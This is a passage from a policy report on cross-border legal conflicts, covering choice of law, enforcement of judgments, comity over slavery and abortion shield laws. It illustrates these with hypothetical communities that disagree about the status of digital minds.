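Benjamin Hansen, Keaton Miller and Caroline Weber measured a similar flow of cannabis in *Federalism, Partial Prohibition, and Cross-Border Sales* (2020). Shops began selling cannabis for recreational use in Washington State in July 2014 and in neighbouring Oregon on 1 October 2015. Using Washington's sales records, they found that sales at Washington shops along the Oregon border fell by 36% as soon as Oregon's market opened. This suggests that a large share of those shops' customers had come from Oregon. Some of the fall may also have come from Washington residents who began shopping in Oregon, where buyers paid no tax on cannabis for the first three months.

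In both cases the more permissive law had effects outside the state that passed it. A gun shop in one state can undermine another state's restrictions, while a ban there does little to stop people from buying guns in the first state. Oregonians stopped crossing into Washington to buy cannabis because Oregon legalised sales too. A state that still wanted prohibition would have had to police its roads or persuade its neighbour to close the shops.

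The river example is a poor model for this case because it assumes that both communities gain from stricter rules. A gun owner who thinks a restriction violates a basic right would not accept a grant as compensation, and someone who has lost a child to a trafficked gun would not accept that the neighbouring state is merely expressing its values. We could give such people negative or very large values of *a*, but the answer would then depend mostly on the numbers we chose.

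Physical goods have to travel, so their effects are strongest nearby. Online services do not have this limit. If Birch banned unpaid digital labour, its residents could still use minds running in Ash, and it would be just as easy if Ash were a thousand kilometres away instead of across the river. No regional government would be large enough to contain that spillover. Birch would have to try to block the services itself or reach an agreement with every community that might host them.

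### Spillovers that force people to deal with each other

The American legal scholars Heather Gerken and Ari Holtzblatt argued in *The Political Safeguards of Horizontal Federalism* (2014) that spillovers can be good for democracy because they create conflict between states. This report has so far treated spillovers only as harms to reduce. When like-minded people live together under their own laws, they can ignore everyone else. A spillover makes them notice people who disagree, and it may force officials who would rather avoid a subject to negotiate or take it to the national legislature. Gerken and Holtzblatt accept that some spillovers do serious harm, but they think the conflict can often be managed through politics, without courts setting strict limits on each state's powers.

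Gerken and Holtzblatt's view challenges the idea that separate communities should affect one another as little as possible. Aggarwal's symmetry problem concerns what Birch would lose by shutting Ash out. Gerken and Holtzblatt's argument implies that Ash would lose something too, because it would never have to justify its treatment of digital minds to anyone who objected.

There is good evidence that spillovers make governments deal with one another. Sigman describes how Oklahoma challenged a permit for a sewage works in Arkansas and Tennessee fought permits for a paper mill just upstream in North Carolina. In 2006 New York City sued 27 gun dealers in five other states, and most of the dealers agreed to let an outside monitor oversee their sales. Farm groups repeatedly went to Congress over California's pork law.

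It is less clear whether these dealings improve matters. Rivers downstream of self-administering states were still dirtier on average despite the complaints, though they might have been even dirtier if no one had complained. Virginia responded to New York's undercover investigations by restricting them on its territory. In 2014, Nebraska and Oklahoma asked the US Supreme Court to stop Colorado's legal cannabis market, saying that drugs from it were crossing their borders. The Court declined to hear the case in 2016 and gave no reasons. The Brazilian committees are the most encouraging example, but the evidence on them comes from very few stations.

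The argument is most persuasive when each side can hurt and help the other. Two towns that both pollute a lake have a reason to bargain, but a town upstream may have no reason to bargain with one downstream. The argument also depends on institutions that American states already share, such as Congress, federal courts and national parties, and Ash and Birch might have none of these. Friction can harden people's views as well as soften them, especially where each side thinks the other is violating someone's basic rights, as has happened in the American conflict over abortion.

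People affected by a spillover also have to live with it while the communities negotiate. A few years of warm water might be worth accepting for a better relationship with Ash, but an engineered virus would leave no time to negotiate. If Birch is right about digital minds, Ash's minds suffer through every year of discussion, and Gerken and Holtzblatt's argument gives them no part in it.

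## How courts choose whose rules apply across a border

Even if Ash and Birch never agree on a common rule, a grant or a compact, their residents will still injure one another and sue, and a judge will have to decide whose law applies. Lawyers call the rules for making that decision choice of law. These rules work without a shared legislature, as long as courts are sometimes willing to apply another community's law.

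Suppose a company in Ash sells medical advice that a digital mind writes. A woman in Birch gets the advice online and follows it, takes the wrong dose of a drug and damages her kidneys. Birch bans such services and makes sellers pay for any harm they cause. Ash allows the services and makes sellers pay only if they were careless. This company was careful, so she would get full compensation under Birch's law and nothing under Ash's.

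### The place of injury

Until the 1960s, almost any American court would have applied the law of the place where she was injured. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted this approach in 1934 in its first "restatement" of the subject, a summary of the law that courts often follow but don't have to. Under the American Law Institute's *1st Restatement of the Conflict of Laws on Torts*, a wrong occurs where the last event needed to make someone liable happens. Here that event is the damage to her kidneys in Birch, so Birch's law applies and she wins.

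This approach is simple, but the result can depend on luck. For a harmful substance, the relevant place is where it takes effect, so if she took the pills at home and fell ill on a trip to a third community, that community's law could govern. The restatement also protected anyone who acted under a privilege granted by the law of the place where they acted. The company might therefore escape liability if Ash's law gave it a positive right to sell the advice, rather than merely leaving the practice unregulated.

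A lawsuit over a car crash helped end the rule's dominance. In September 1960 Georgia Babcock left Rochester, New York, for a weekend in Canada with her friends Mr. and Mrs. Jackson. Mr. Jackson drove into a stone wall in Ontario, and Babcock was badly hurt. New York law let her sue him, but an Ontario statute barred passengers from suing a driver who carried them for free. The lower courts applied Ontario law and dismissed her case.

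In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), five of the seven judges on the New York Court of Appeals disagreed. They considered why Ontario had passed its statute, which was reportedly to stop passengers and drivers from colluding to defraud insurance companies. Ontario had no reason to protect a New York driver's insurer, while New York had reason to want its injured resident compensated. The judges added that Ontario's rules of the road would almost certainly have applied if the dispute had been over how Mr. Jackson drove. Different issues in one case could therefore fall under different laws.

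Judge John Van Voorhis, dissenting, expected confusion because passengers from different states in the same car might have different rights against the driver. An online service with users in a hundred communities would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

### False and true conflicts

The reasoning in *Babcock* resembles interest analysis, a method that the law professor Brainerd Currie had been developing since the late 1950s. A judge works out the purpose of each law and whether applying it to these parties would serve that purpose. In a false conflict, of which Babcock's crash is the standard example, only one community's purpose is at stake, and the judge applies that community's law.

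The kidney case is a true conflict. Birch bans the service to protect people in Birch, while Ash limits liability to protect companies that work in Ash. Currie thought judges should not weigh one government's interests against another's, so he wanted each court to apply its own law in a true conflict. The woman would then win in Birch and lose in Ash, and both sides would have a reason to file first.

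In 1963, William Baxter, another law professor, proposed a way to avoid this. Under his test of comparative impairment, the judge asks which community's policy would be impaired more if its law didn't apply. Without Birch's law, any company could evade the ban by working from Ash. If Ash's law didn't apply, the company would have to turn away customers from Birch but could still sell to everyone else. Birch's law therefore probably applies.

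California's courts use this test. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokers in Georgia had secretly recorded calls with clients in California. Georgia allowed this if one person on the call consented, while California required everyone's consent. The California Supreme Court applied California law, partly because the firm could comply with both states' laws by telling callers about the recording. But it refused to award damages for past calls, since the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia law. A judge could treat the Ash company the same way the first time such a case arose.

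Comparative impairment is harder to apply when a law expresses a moral belief. A judge can estimate how many sales Ash would lose, but it's less clear how to compare that loss with damage to Birch's belief that digital minds are persons. In the California pork case, Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether judges can make such comparisons.

The Second Restatement (1971) gave courts a looser test, which is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The American Law Institute's *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022) lists the places of injury and conduct and where the parties live among the relevant connections in an injury case. In the kidney case these are evenly divided. The Second Restatement breaks such ties in most personal injury cases by starting from the law of the place of injury, so Birch's law would probably apply again, though a judge who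 preferred Ash's law could find reasons to apply it.

### Newer rules

American courts have tended to apply whichever law is better for the victim. *Plaintiff's Choice of Law in Cross-Border Tort Conflicts* (Symeonides, 2024) examines 105 cases, from states that had abandoned the old rule, in which someone in one state injured someone from another. In 48 of them, as in the kidney case, the law of the place of injury was better for the victim, and courts applied it in 43. In the other 57, the law of the place of conduct was better, and courts applied it in 47. Someone who acts across a border therefore usually has to meet the stricter of the two laws.

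Symeonides sees this agreement among courts using different methods as a sign that the results are sound. The results could also partly reflect sympathy for local victims, if most victims sued at home. His figures leave out cases about defective products, and a court might treat an AI service as a product.

The American Law Institute is now writing a Third Restatement. Its members approved a chapter on injuries in 2023. Under that chapter, the law of the place of conduct would apply in a case like this one, unless the victim shows that injury in her own state was reasonably foreseeable, in which case her state's law would apply. According to the Institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026), members approved a sixth draft that May, covering trusts, contracts, agency and business organizations. Courts may already cite the approved parts as the Institute's position.

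Symeonides illustrates foreseeability with a chemical plant near a state line, whose owner should expect the wind to carry fumes across. The owner of an online service can foresee users almost everywhere, so the requirement may do little to protect them. The requirement would protect the Ash company better if it depended on whether the company knew it had customers in Birch or had tried to keep them out.

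European courts follow something closer to the old rule. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, the law of the country where the damage occurs usually applies, wherever the conduct took place. If both parties live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A judge can depart from either rule when the case is clearly more closely connected with another country.

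Under Article 17, a judge who applies Birch's law must still take account of Ash's safety rules as facts when assessing the company's conduct. This could help the company if Birch required proof of carelessness, but not under a law that makes sellers pay for all harm. Rome II also lets victims of environmental damage choose between the laws of the two places, so if Ash and Birch adopted it, a fishery in Birch could pick whichever law awarded it more for its dead fish.

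Rome II determines which country's law a court uses but doesn't make those laws alike. The European Commission had proposed common rules to make it easier to claim compensation for harm from AI, but formally withdrew them in October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

| Method | What decides | Bad medical advice from Ash | Babcock's right to sue |
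|---|---|---|---|
| Place of injury | Where the last event needed for liability occurs | Birch's law, unless Ash's law granted a privilege | Ontario's law |
| Interest analysis | Whose purposes are at stake; if both, the court's own law | Birch's law in Birch, Ash's in Ash | New York's law |
| Comparative impairment | Whose policy would suffer more by giving way | Probably Birch's law | New York's law |
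| Second Restatement | Which state has the most significant relationship | Probably Birch's law | New York's law |
| Third Restatement (draft) | For cross-border injury, whether it was foreseeable; for who bears a loss, a home the parties share | Birch's law if injury there was foreseeable | New York's law |
| Rome II | Where the damage occurs, or a home the parties share | Birch's law | New York's law |

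### Whether courts favour their own law and people

The newer methods give judges more freedom, which they could use to help their neighbours or to avoid learning foreign law. Patrick Borchers's *The Choice-of-Law Revolution* (1992) compared reported American cases and found that courts using the newer methods applied their own law and favoured local parties and plaintiffs more often than courts that kept the old rule. Which of the newer methods they used made little difference. Stuart Thiel's *Choice of Law and the Home-Court Advantage* (2000) also reported evidence of an advantage for the home side.

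Later studies are more reassuring. Whytock (2009), in *Myth of Mess?*, studied published decisions by federal trial judges in international injury cases and found no bias towards American law, American parties or plaintiffs. Klerman (2023), in *Bias in Choice of Law*, examined car accident cases from 1963 to 2018. He found some bias towards local residents in state courts but not in federal ones, some bias towards plaintiffs in both, and none towards the court's own law.

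These findings are compatible because the studies cover different courts and kinds of case. But they all rely on reported decisions, which are an unusual sample of disputes because plaintiffs choose where to sue and the parties often settle when the outcome is obvious.

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a realistic but invented car accident case. Some judges were supposed to use Wyoming's rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, and others South Dakota's looser modern standard. About 77% followed the clear rule, and fewer than half followed the standard. Making one party more sympathetic had no detectable effect. The sample was small and nobody could appeal the decisions, but even the clear rule left more uncertainty than one might expect.

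Bias against outsiders may affect the rest of a trial too. ELS Blog's *Experimental Evidence Related to Diversity Jurisdiction's Assumptions* (2026) describes experiments by Daniel Klerman and Jonathan Nash, who found some bias against defendants from other states, though it was neither large nor consistent. In surveys, people said they preferred people from their own state and thought companies from elsewhere cared less about safety. Jurors in Birch who think the company enslaves people would probably be much harsher. Ash and Birch could reduce this bias by sending such cases to a joint court with judges from both, if they could agree on one.

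### Reaching the defendant and collecting the money

A favourable choice of law does little for the woman if she can't bring the company to court or collect what it owes her. The court must first have jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. American courts generally require the defendant to have created some connection with the state where the case is brought. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the US Supreme Court let a Californian actress sue Florida journalists in California over an article about her life there. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), it refused to let two gamblers sue a Georgia policeman in Nevada for seizing their cash at Atlanta's airport. The gamblers felt the loss in Nevada, but that wasn't enough because the policeman had done nothing there.

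The Ash company has a stronger connection with Birch if it advertises there and accepts Birch's currency than if a Birch resident hides her location to use its service.

In Europe's leading case, *Bier v. Mines de Potasse d'Alsace* (1976), a French mine was dumping salt into the Rhine, and a Dutch plant nursery downstream said the water was damaging its crops. The European Court of Justice ruled that the nursery could sue either where the damage occurred or where the salt entered the river. Birch's fishery would have the same choice under that rule.

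If the company has no property in Birch, the woman must ask a court in Ash to enforce the judgment. The Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause requires American states to enforce one another's judgments, even when they dislike the result. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), the Supreme Court made Mississippi honour a Missouri judgment for a debt from a gambling deal in cotton futures, although the deal took place in Mississippi and was illegal there.

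Penal judgments are an exception. The leading case is *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). New York made company directors who signed false reports personally liable for the company's debts. A creditor won a judgment against one such director in New York, but Maryland's courts refused to enforce it because they considered the liability a punishment. The Supreme Court held that the test is whether a law punishes an offence against the public or gives an injured person a private remedy. New York's law gave creditors a private remedy, so Maryland could not reject the judgment as penal.

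On this test, the woman's compensation would count as private, and a fine that Birch's government imposed would usually count as penal. The distinction is less clear when a government sues for a civil penalty. SCOCAblog's *A federal rule change could moot interstate battles over mifepristone* discusses such a case between Texas and New York over abortion pills, and suggests that the state's attorney general having brought the case may matter.

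Independent countries have no such duty to enforce one another's judgments unless they sign a treaty. They often do so anyway out of comity, a willingness to respect another jurisdiction's laws and judgments without being forced to. Comity works well while each side expects to need the other's help. Ash has a reason to honour Birch's judgments over broken contracts if its own companies want to collect debts in Birch, but it has less reason to honour a judgment that treats Ash's main industry as slavery.

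### Laws that a court will not apply

Courts may refuse to apply a foreign law that offends their own community's basic values. Lawyers call this the public policy exception, and it is supposed to be narrow. In *Loucks v. Standard Oil* (1918), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo explained that a foreign law isn't offensive just because it is different. Massachusetts calculated compensation for a death differently from New York, but his court applied the Massachusetts law.

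Suppose a digital mind escapes from Ash to Birch and sues its former owner for ten years of unpaid work. The work and the injury both happened in Ash, so most of the methods lead to Ash's law, under which the mind is property and can't sue. Birch's judges would almost certainly refuse to apply that law. They would refuse even more firmly if the owner sued to get the mind back. American courts once faced this problem with people who had escaped from slavery.

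The exception lets Birch's courts refuse to take part in what Birch thinks is wrong, but it doesn't help the minds still in Ash. Ash's courts could use it in return to reject Birch's judgment for unpaid wages. Frequent use is also dangerous, because two communities that find most of each other's laws offensive would soon stop applying them at all.

Inside the United States, the public policy exception applies to laws but hardly at all to judgments. SCOCAblog quotes the Supreme Court as saying there is "no roving 'public policy exception'" to the duty to honour other states' judgments. A state may therefore refuse to apply a law it abhors but still have to enforce another state's judgment based on that law. Winning first in a friendly court is valuable for this reason. Ash and Birch would have to decide whether they trust each other enough to accept such a strict duty.

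### Choosing a law by contract

The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in their contract which law governs it. *A Short History of the Choice-of-Law Clause* cites a finding that 75% of public companies' material contracts do so. These clauses also leave judges less room to favour their own law.

In *The Law Market* (2009), the legal scholars Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein argue that such clauses also make communities compete. When a company can choose Ash's law without moving there, Birch loses legal business if its own law is bad, so its lawyers and firms have a reason to press for better law. This form of exit lets people leave a law they dislike while keeping their homes and friends, so the competition doesn't depend on many of them being willing to move.

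Competition can also defeat a community's own policies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court let national banks charge customers in other states the interest rates that the bank's home state allowed. South Dakota then removed its limits, and Citibank moved its credit card business there. Borrowers may have gained easier access to credit, but other states could no longer apply their own limits to many of the cards their residents used.

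A contract can affect people who didn't sign it. A customer in Birch could use a service in Ash to fake a recording of her neighbour. Neither the neighbour nor the digital mind that made the recording agreed to Ash's law. A clause in the contract can settle what the company and the customer owe each other, but if it also settled what they owe everyone else, two people could agree to take away a third person's rights.

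O'Hara and Ribstein would still let a legislature state explicitly which of its rules a contract can't avoid, so that voters can see and debate the exceptions. This works less well when a new AI service causes harm before legislators know to pass a law.

Courts already limit contract clauses that choose which law applies. Under the Second Restatement, a judge can reject the chosen law if it conflicts with a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest and whose law would otherwise apply. European consumers usually keep the mandatory protections of their home country when a business targets customers there. Even if the woman with damaged kidneys clicked to accept Ash's law, a court in Birch would probably ignore the clause.

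### Yahoo! and two laws on one website

In 2000, people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo!'s American auction site, although French law banned displaying it for sale. Two French groups that campaign against racism and antisemitism sued Yahoo! in Paris. Yahoo! argued that the site was American, that the US Constitution protected the listings, and that it couldn't tell which visitors were French. Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez noticed that the company was already showing French visitors advertisements in French, which suggested that it could identify at least some of them.

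The judge asked three experts whether Yahoo! could keep French users away from the items. They estimated that it could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked users to state their nationality. He gave Yahoo! three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

Yahoo! soon banned most such items from its auctions everywhere, saying it had decided to do so independently of the order. It also asked an American court to declare the French order unenforceable. It won in 2001 but lost in the federal appeals court in 2006. Three of the eleven appeals judges thought the court had no power over the French groups. Another three thought it did, but that the dispute wasn't ready for decision. Those six votes were enough to dismiss the case, so the appeals court never decided whether Americans' right to free speech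 would have blocked the French order.

The order required Yahoo! to block only users in France, though many people took the case as proof that one country could censor the whole internet. But separating those users from the rest was expensive and unreliable, and a company in that position may find it easier to apply the stricter rule to everyone. Justice Kavanaugh had a similar worry about California's pork law, although information is much easier than pork to sort by destination.

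### What AI agents could do

An AI agent could do this sorting far more precisely than Yahoo! could in 2000. Before giving medical advice, the Ash company's agent could check where the customer lives, look up the rules there, and answer, add a warning or refuse. It could treat each step separately, because one community's law might govern the advice and other laws the payment, the stored health records and the delivery of the drug.

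People can often obey several laws at once even when the laws look opposed. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), British insurers argued that an American court should not apply American competition law to conduct that was lawful in Britain. The US Supreme Court saw no conflict that might justify declining to apply American law, because British law didn't require the conduct and the insurers could have obeyed both. Ash likewise permits its companies to sell medical advice in Birch but doesn't require them to, so they can obey Birch's ban without breaking Ash's law.

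However, an agent that obeyed every community's bans everywhere would be nearly useless. If 100 communities each banned discussion of a different 1% of all subjects, it could discuss nothing. An agent that applied only the bans of the customer's own community could discuss 99% of subjects with each customer, and each community would remain free to differ from its neighbours.

Even the most skilled agent cannot obey both laws when one requires what the other forbids. Since 2018, EU law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran, while the United States can punish companies that break those sanctions. A company subject to both can ask the European Commission for an exemption, leave one of the markets or risk a penalty. Similarly, Ash might require every agent to report where an escaped digital mind is, and Birch might make reporting it a crime. The agent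 could warn its owner about the contradiction before entering either market, but only Ash and Birch could remove the contradiction.

Under the First Restatement, if one state's law required someone to act, they were not liable for the results in another state. That seems fair to a person facing conflicting laws, but it would make it easy for Ash to get around Birch's laws. Ash could require its companies to do what it now only permits, and they could then say they had no choice.

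Agents could also exploit choice-of-law rules. If the place of conduct determined which law applied, a company could choose its own law by moving its agent's computation to another community, which takes seconds. The place of injury is harder to manipulate because the injured woman stays in Birch. Klerman and Spamann found that judges do not always follow even clear rules, so an agent's legal predictions would still sometimes be wrong.

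An agent can't reliably apply the law of each user's home community unless it can verify where the user lives. Revealing this is harmless for most purchases, but someone in Ash who wants to ask a foreign service how to leave might be safer if nobody knew where she lived. If the agent can verify her location, Ash may be able to make it report her question or refuse to answer.

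## Two breakdowns: slavery and abortion in the United States

Choice-of-law rules work only while judges are willing to apply laws they dislike. American courts largely lost that willingness over slavery before the Civil War, and states are now losing it over abortion. In both conflicts the states shared a constitution, a Supreme Court and a duty to honour one another's judgments.

### How comity over slavery ended

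After independence, the northern states began to abolish slavery while the southern states kept it. Some southerners brought enslaved people with them when they visited the North. The historian Paul Finkelman shows in *An Imperfect Union* (1981) that for decades each side accommodated the other's law. Pennsylvania's abolition act of 1780 let visitors keep slaves in the state for up to six months, and New York later allowed nine. Southern courts often recognised freedom that people had gained in the North. In *Winny v. Whitesides* (1824), for example, Missouri's highest court freed a woman because her owners had earlier kept her in Illinois, where slavery was illegal.

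Massachusetts broke with this practice in *Commonwealth v. Aves* (1836). Mary Slater of New Orleans had brought Med, a six-year-old enslaved girl, on a visit to Boston, and local abolitionists went to court to free her. Slater's side argued that comity required Massachusetts to respect Louisiana's law for the length of a visit. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw replied that comity covered ordinary property, but slavery was contrary to natural right and could exist only where local law created it. Massachusetts had no such law, so nobody could hold Med there or take her away against her will. Shaw left open whether the same rule applied to an owner who was only passing through.

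His ruling did not cover people who had escaped, because the Constitution required free states to give them up. But slave catchers sometimes seized free people, so Pennsylvania required anyone removing an alleged fugitive to get a certificate from a judge. In 1837 Edward Prigg took Margaret Morgan and her children to Maryland without a certificate, although at least one of the children had been born in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania convicted him of kidnapping. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), holding that an owner could seize a fugitive without the state's permission. Justice Joseph Story added that states did not have to use their own officials to help return fugitives.

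Several northern states took up that offer by passing personal liberty laws. In 1843 Massachusetts barred its judges and police from helping slave catchers and closed its jails to them. Northerners could see this as staying out of the matter, but Southerners saw a state breaking a promise in the Constitution by doing nothing.

Congress responded with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which made it much harder for Northerners to stay out of returning people to slavery. Federal commissioners now decided fugitive cases without a jury, and the accused could not testify. A commissioner earned $10 for sending someone into slavery and $5 for letting them go. Officers could order bystanders, even in free states, to help with a capture, and anyone who hid a fugitive risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. After Commissioner Edward Loring sent Anthony Burns back to Virginia in 1854, Massachusetts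 passed a tougher personal liberty law, and it later removed Loring from his other job as a state judge.

Southern courts also became less willing to honour free states' laws. Dred Scott's owner, an army surgeon, had taken him to live in the free state of Illinois and in a territory where Congress had banned slavery. Missouri's precedents favoured freeing him, but in 1852 its Supreme Court refused, complaining that a "dark and fell spirit" had taken hold of other states. Missouri courts had once honoured Illinois law as a courtesy, but the judges now thought doing so helped people who wanted to destroy slavery everywhere.

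Mississippi's highest court went further in *Mitchell v. Wells* (1859). Nancy Wells's father, who was also her owner, had freed her in Ohio and left her money in his will. The court would not let her collect it. The majority asked whether Mississippi would have to respect Ohio's decision if Ohio made chimpanzees citizens. Ash's judges could ask the same question about a digital mind that Birch had declared a person.

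Scott's later case reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that Black Americans could not be US citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. Many northerners, including Abraham Lincoln, feared that the next ruling would stop free states from banning slavery.

A case already in New York's courts might have produced such a ruling. In 1852 Jonathan and Juliet Lemmon, who were moving from Virginia to Texas, stopped in New York City to change ships, bringing eight enslaved people with them. New York had repealed its nine-month rule in 1841. Louis Napoleon, a free Black New Yorker, asked a judge to release the eight, and the judge did. Local businessmen raised about $5,000 to compensate the Lemmons, but Virginia paid for an appeal because the money did not restore the right to travel with slaves. New York's highest court upheld the judge's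 decision in *Lemmon v. People* (1860), by five votes to three. The Civil War began before the US Supreme Court could hear the case. When South Carolina seceded in December 1860, its declaration listed New York's refusal of transit among its grievances.

Each side could point to real intrusions. South Carolina had been jailing free Black sailors when their ships docked at Charleston, and it drove out a lawyer whom Massachusetts sent to challenge the practice. Southerners objected to antislavery papers arriving by mail. In 1835 Alabama indicted the publishing agent of the American Anti-Slavery Society for sending one and asked New York to hand him over. New York's governor refused because the man had never been in Alabama and so could not have fled from it.

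### How abortion shield laws work

New York gave a similar answer in 2025, this time about abortion pills.

States also disagreed about abortion before *Roe v. Wade* (1973) imposed a national rule. After New York legalised abortion in 1970, many women travelled there from states that banned it. This caused some friction, even though the abortions took place outside those states. Virginia, for instance, convicted a newspaper editor for advertising a New York referral service.

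Federal rules let doctors prescribe abortion pills after an online consultation and send them by post, so women in the 13 states that banned abortion after *Dobbs* can now have an abortion at home without having to travel or move. *Inside the legal fight over the telehealth clinics*, in the Lincoln Daily News, lists eight states whose laws protect doctors who prescribe and send the pills to patients in other states: California, Colorado, Maine, Massachusetts, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont and Washington.

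The many clauses in these shield laws each block a different step that another state would take against a doctor. The *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint*, which opened Louisiana, Arkansas, and Alabama's lawsuit against three of the shield states, lists the common clauses.

| What the other state wants to do | How shield laws commonly block it |
|---|---|
| Find out who sent the pills | They allow anonymous or nearly anonymous mailing and keep abortion data in prescription databases private |
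| Gather evidence | They forbid officials, and some private bodies, to cooperate with investigators |
| Put the doctor on trial | They bar extradition |
| Collect money from the doctor | They refuse to recognise the other state's judgments, and some let people countersue whoever brought the case |
| End the doctor's career | They forbid professional discipline and the loss of insurance over the same conduct |

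The details differ between states. According to the ACLJ (2026), a conservative legal group that supports the lawsuit, New York officials may not help other states' investigators, but they may still look into the same acts to enforce New York's own laws. In California, officials can investigate inside the state but cannot pass on what they learn.

*Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court* (Henderson 2026) reports that the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, counted 91,000 telehealth abortions in states with total bans in 2025, or about 7,600 a month. A separate count by the Society of Family Planning found about 15,000 a month under shield laws by June 2025, according to News From The States, but it includes states that restrict abortion without banning it. For Louisiana alone, Guttmacher's figure works out to about 780 a month, while the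 three states' complaint uses the Society's count to estimate roughly 1,000. By any of these counts, the bans prevent far fewer abortions than intended.

### The cases against Margaret Carpenter

Texas sued Dr Margaret Carpenter, who practises in New York, for prescribing abortion pills to a woman near Dallas. Carpenter did not respond, and in February 2025 a Texas judge ruled against her by default and imposed a civil penalty of $100,000, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Reproductive Health Care Shield Laws*. The 19th (2025), a news organisation, gives the total as $113,000.

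To collect the money, Texas had to file the judgment in Ulster County, where Carpenter lives. The acting county clerk, Taylor Bruck, refused twice, citing the shield law. Brookings' *Louisiana raises the stakes in the state abortion wars* reports that Letitia James, New York's attorney general, commended him. Texas then sued Bruck in New York, arguing that the Constitution required him to file the judgment.

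The New York court avoided that question. Texas had raised full faith and credit in its written arguments, but its petition did not challenge the shield law as unconstitutional, so the court said the law's constitutionality was "not at issue". Alicia Bannon of the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute, expects the argument to return in later cases. The outcome would depend largely on whether the penalty counts as penal. Texas's position looks weak on this point because its government brought the case and the money would punish Carpenter rather than compensate anyone. But shield laws may be more vulnerable to civil judgments than to criminal charges, according to SCOCAblog.

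Louisiana tried criminal law, indicting Carpenter in January 2025 over pills for a teenager there. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused to extradite her. The Constitution requires states to hand over people who "flee from justice", but Carpenter had not been in Louisiana. Governors once had more freedom to refuse. In *Kentucky v. Dennison* (1861), Ohio's governor would not hand over a man accused of helping an enslaved woman escape. The US Supreme Court held that he had a duty to do so but that no federal court could make him. The Court abandoned that limit in 1987, so Hochul's refusal rests on Carpenter never having fled. A law review article, *Interjurisdictional Abortion Wars* (2026), accepts that Louisiana can claim jurisdiction over Carpenter but argues that this gives it no right to make New York extradite her.

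Elections can change how aggressively a state pursues out-of-state providers. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued two more of them in early 2026, one in California and one in Delaware, then dropped both cases on 20 November as he prepared to leave office. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas drops abortion pill lawsuits against out-of-state medical providers* (2026), a reprint from the Texas Tribune, reports that his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, has promised not to bring such cases. But Johnson cannot end all of them, because a Texas law called House Bill 7 lets private citizens sue people who mail abortion pills to or from the state. A Texan is already suing one of the California doctors, Remy Coeytaux. A court might find it harder to dismiss a private plaintiff's award as a penalty, at least if the plaintiff was injured himself.

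### Louisiana v. New York

On 30 September 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the US Supreme Court to let them sue New York, Massachusetts and California there directly. The Constitution allows states to sue each other in the Supreme Court, but the Court rarely agrees to hear such cases. The plaintiff states want the Court to declare the shield laws unconstitutional and stop officials from enforcing them.

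They make four legal claims:

- Shield laws break the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which covers other states' laws as well as their judgments.
- They violate the equal sovereignty of the states, a principle the Court used in 2013 to strike down part of a federal voting law. The three states say their opponents are making abortion policy for the whole country.
- They are a public nuisance under federal common law, which judges have used to settle disputes between states over such things as Chicago's sewage flowing towards Missouri.
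- They violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that pork producers used without success against California.

To accept the nuisance claim, judges would have to treat a moral dispute much like Ash's dispute with Birch over the river. Everyone could agree that sewage was unwelcome in Missouri, but the recipients of these pills ordered them. According to Henderson, the complaint even compares sending the pills to mailing anthrax and bombs.

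The full faith and credit claim has a stronger precedent. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2016), the Court stopped Nevada from awarding more damages against a California agency than Nevada law allowed against Nevada's own agencies. It said a state may not adopt a "policy of hostility" to another state's laws. The ACLJ argues that New York shows such hostility when it investigates conduct for its own purposes but refuses to help another state investigate the same conduct.

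The three defendants answered on 30 November with a *Brief in Opposition* (2026). They argue that other courts can decide these questions, that the claims have no merit and that the plaintiffs lack standing, meaning they have not suffered the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue. Lower courts do have related cases before them. The three plaintiff states also sued in Louisiana, against 30 pill providers and their officers, on the day they went to the Supreme Court.

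The dispute over standing depends on whether the plaintiffs can challenge a shield law as a whole or only clause by clause. The plaintiffs say the clauses work together, because a doctor who was safe from extradition might still stop if she could lose her licence. The defendants say the plaintiffs cannot challenge all the clauses together and have not shown that any of them causes the harm. The plaintiffs' account of why doctors feel safe is plausible. But a judge normally has to find a particular law invalid, and a state may be free to refuse extradition even if it must enforce a judgment. A win for the plaintiffs would also leave five other states' shield laws in place, though the ruling would presumably threaten those too.

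Law professor Mary Ziegler told the Associated Press that the plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they had first asked the highest court of a shield state to make its officials cooperate (ABC News, *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court*, 2026). The Court also tends to avoid disputes like this between states. It declined to hear the case against Colorado's cannabis market, and in 2026 it declined to hear Florida's complaint that California and Washington were breaking federal safety and immigration laws, as law professor Steve Vladeck describes in *230. Florida v. California*. Eighteen other attorneys general and 52 members of Congress, all Republicans, have urged the Court to take the abortion case. As of 3 December 2026, it had not said whether it would.

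### Who is reaching across the border

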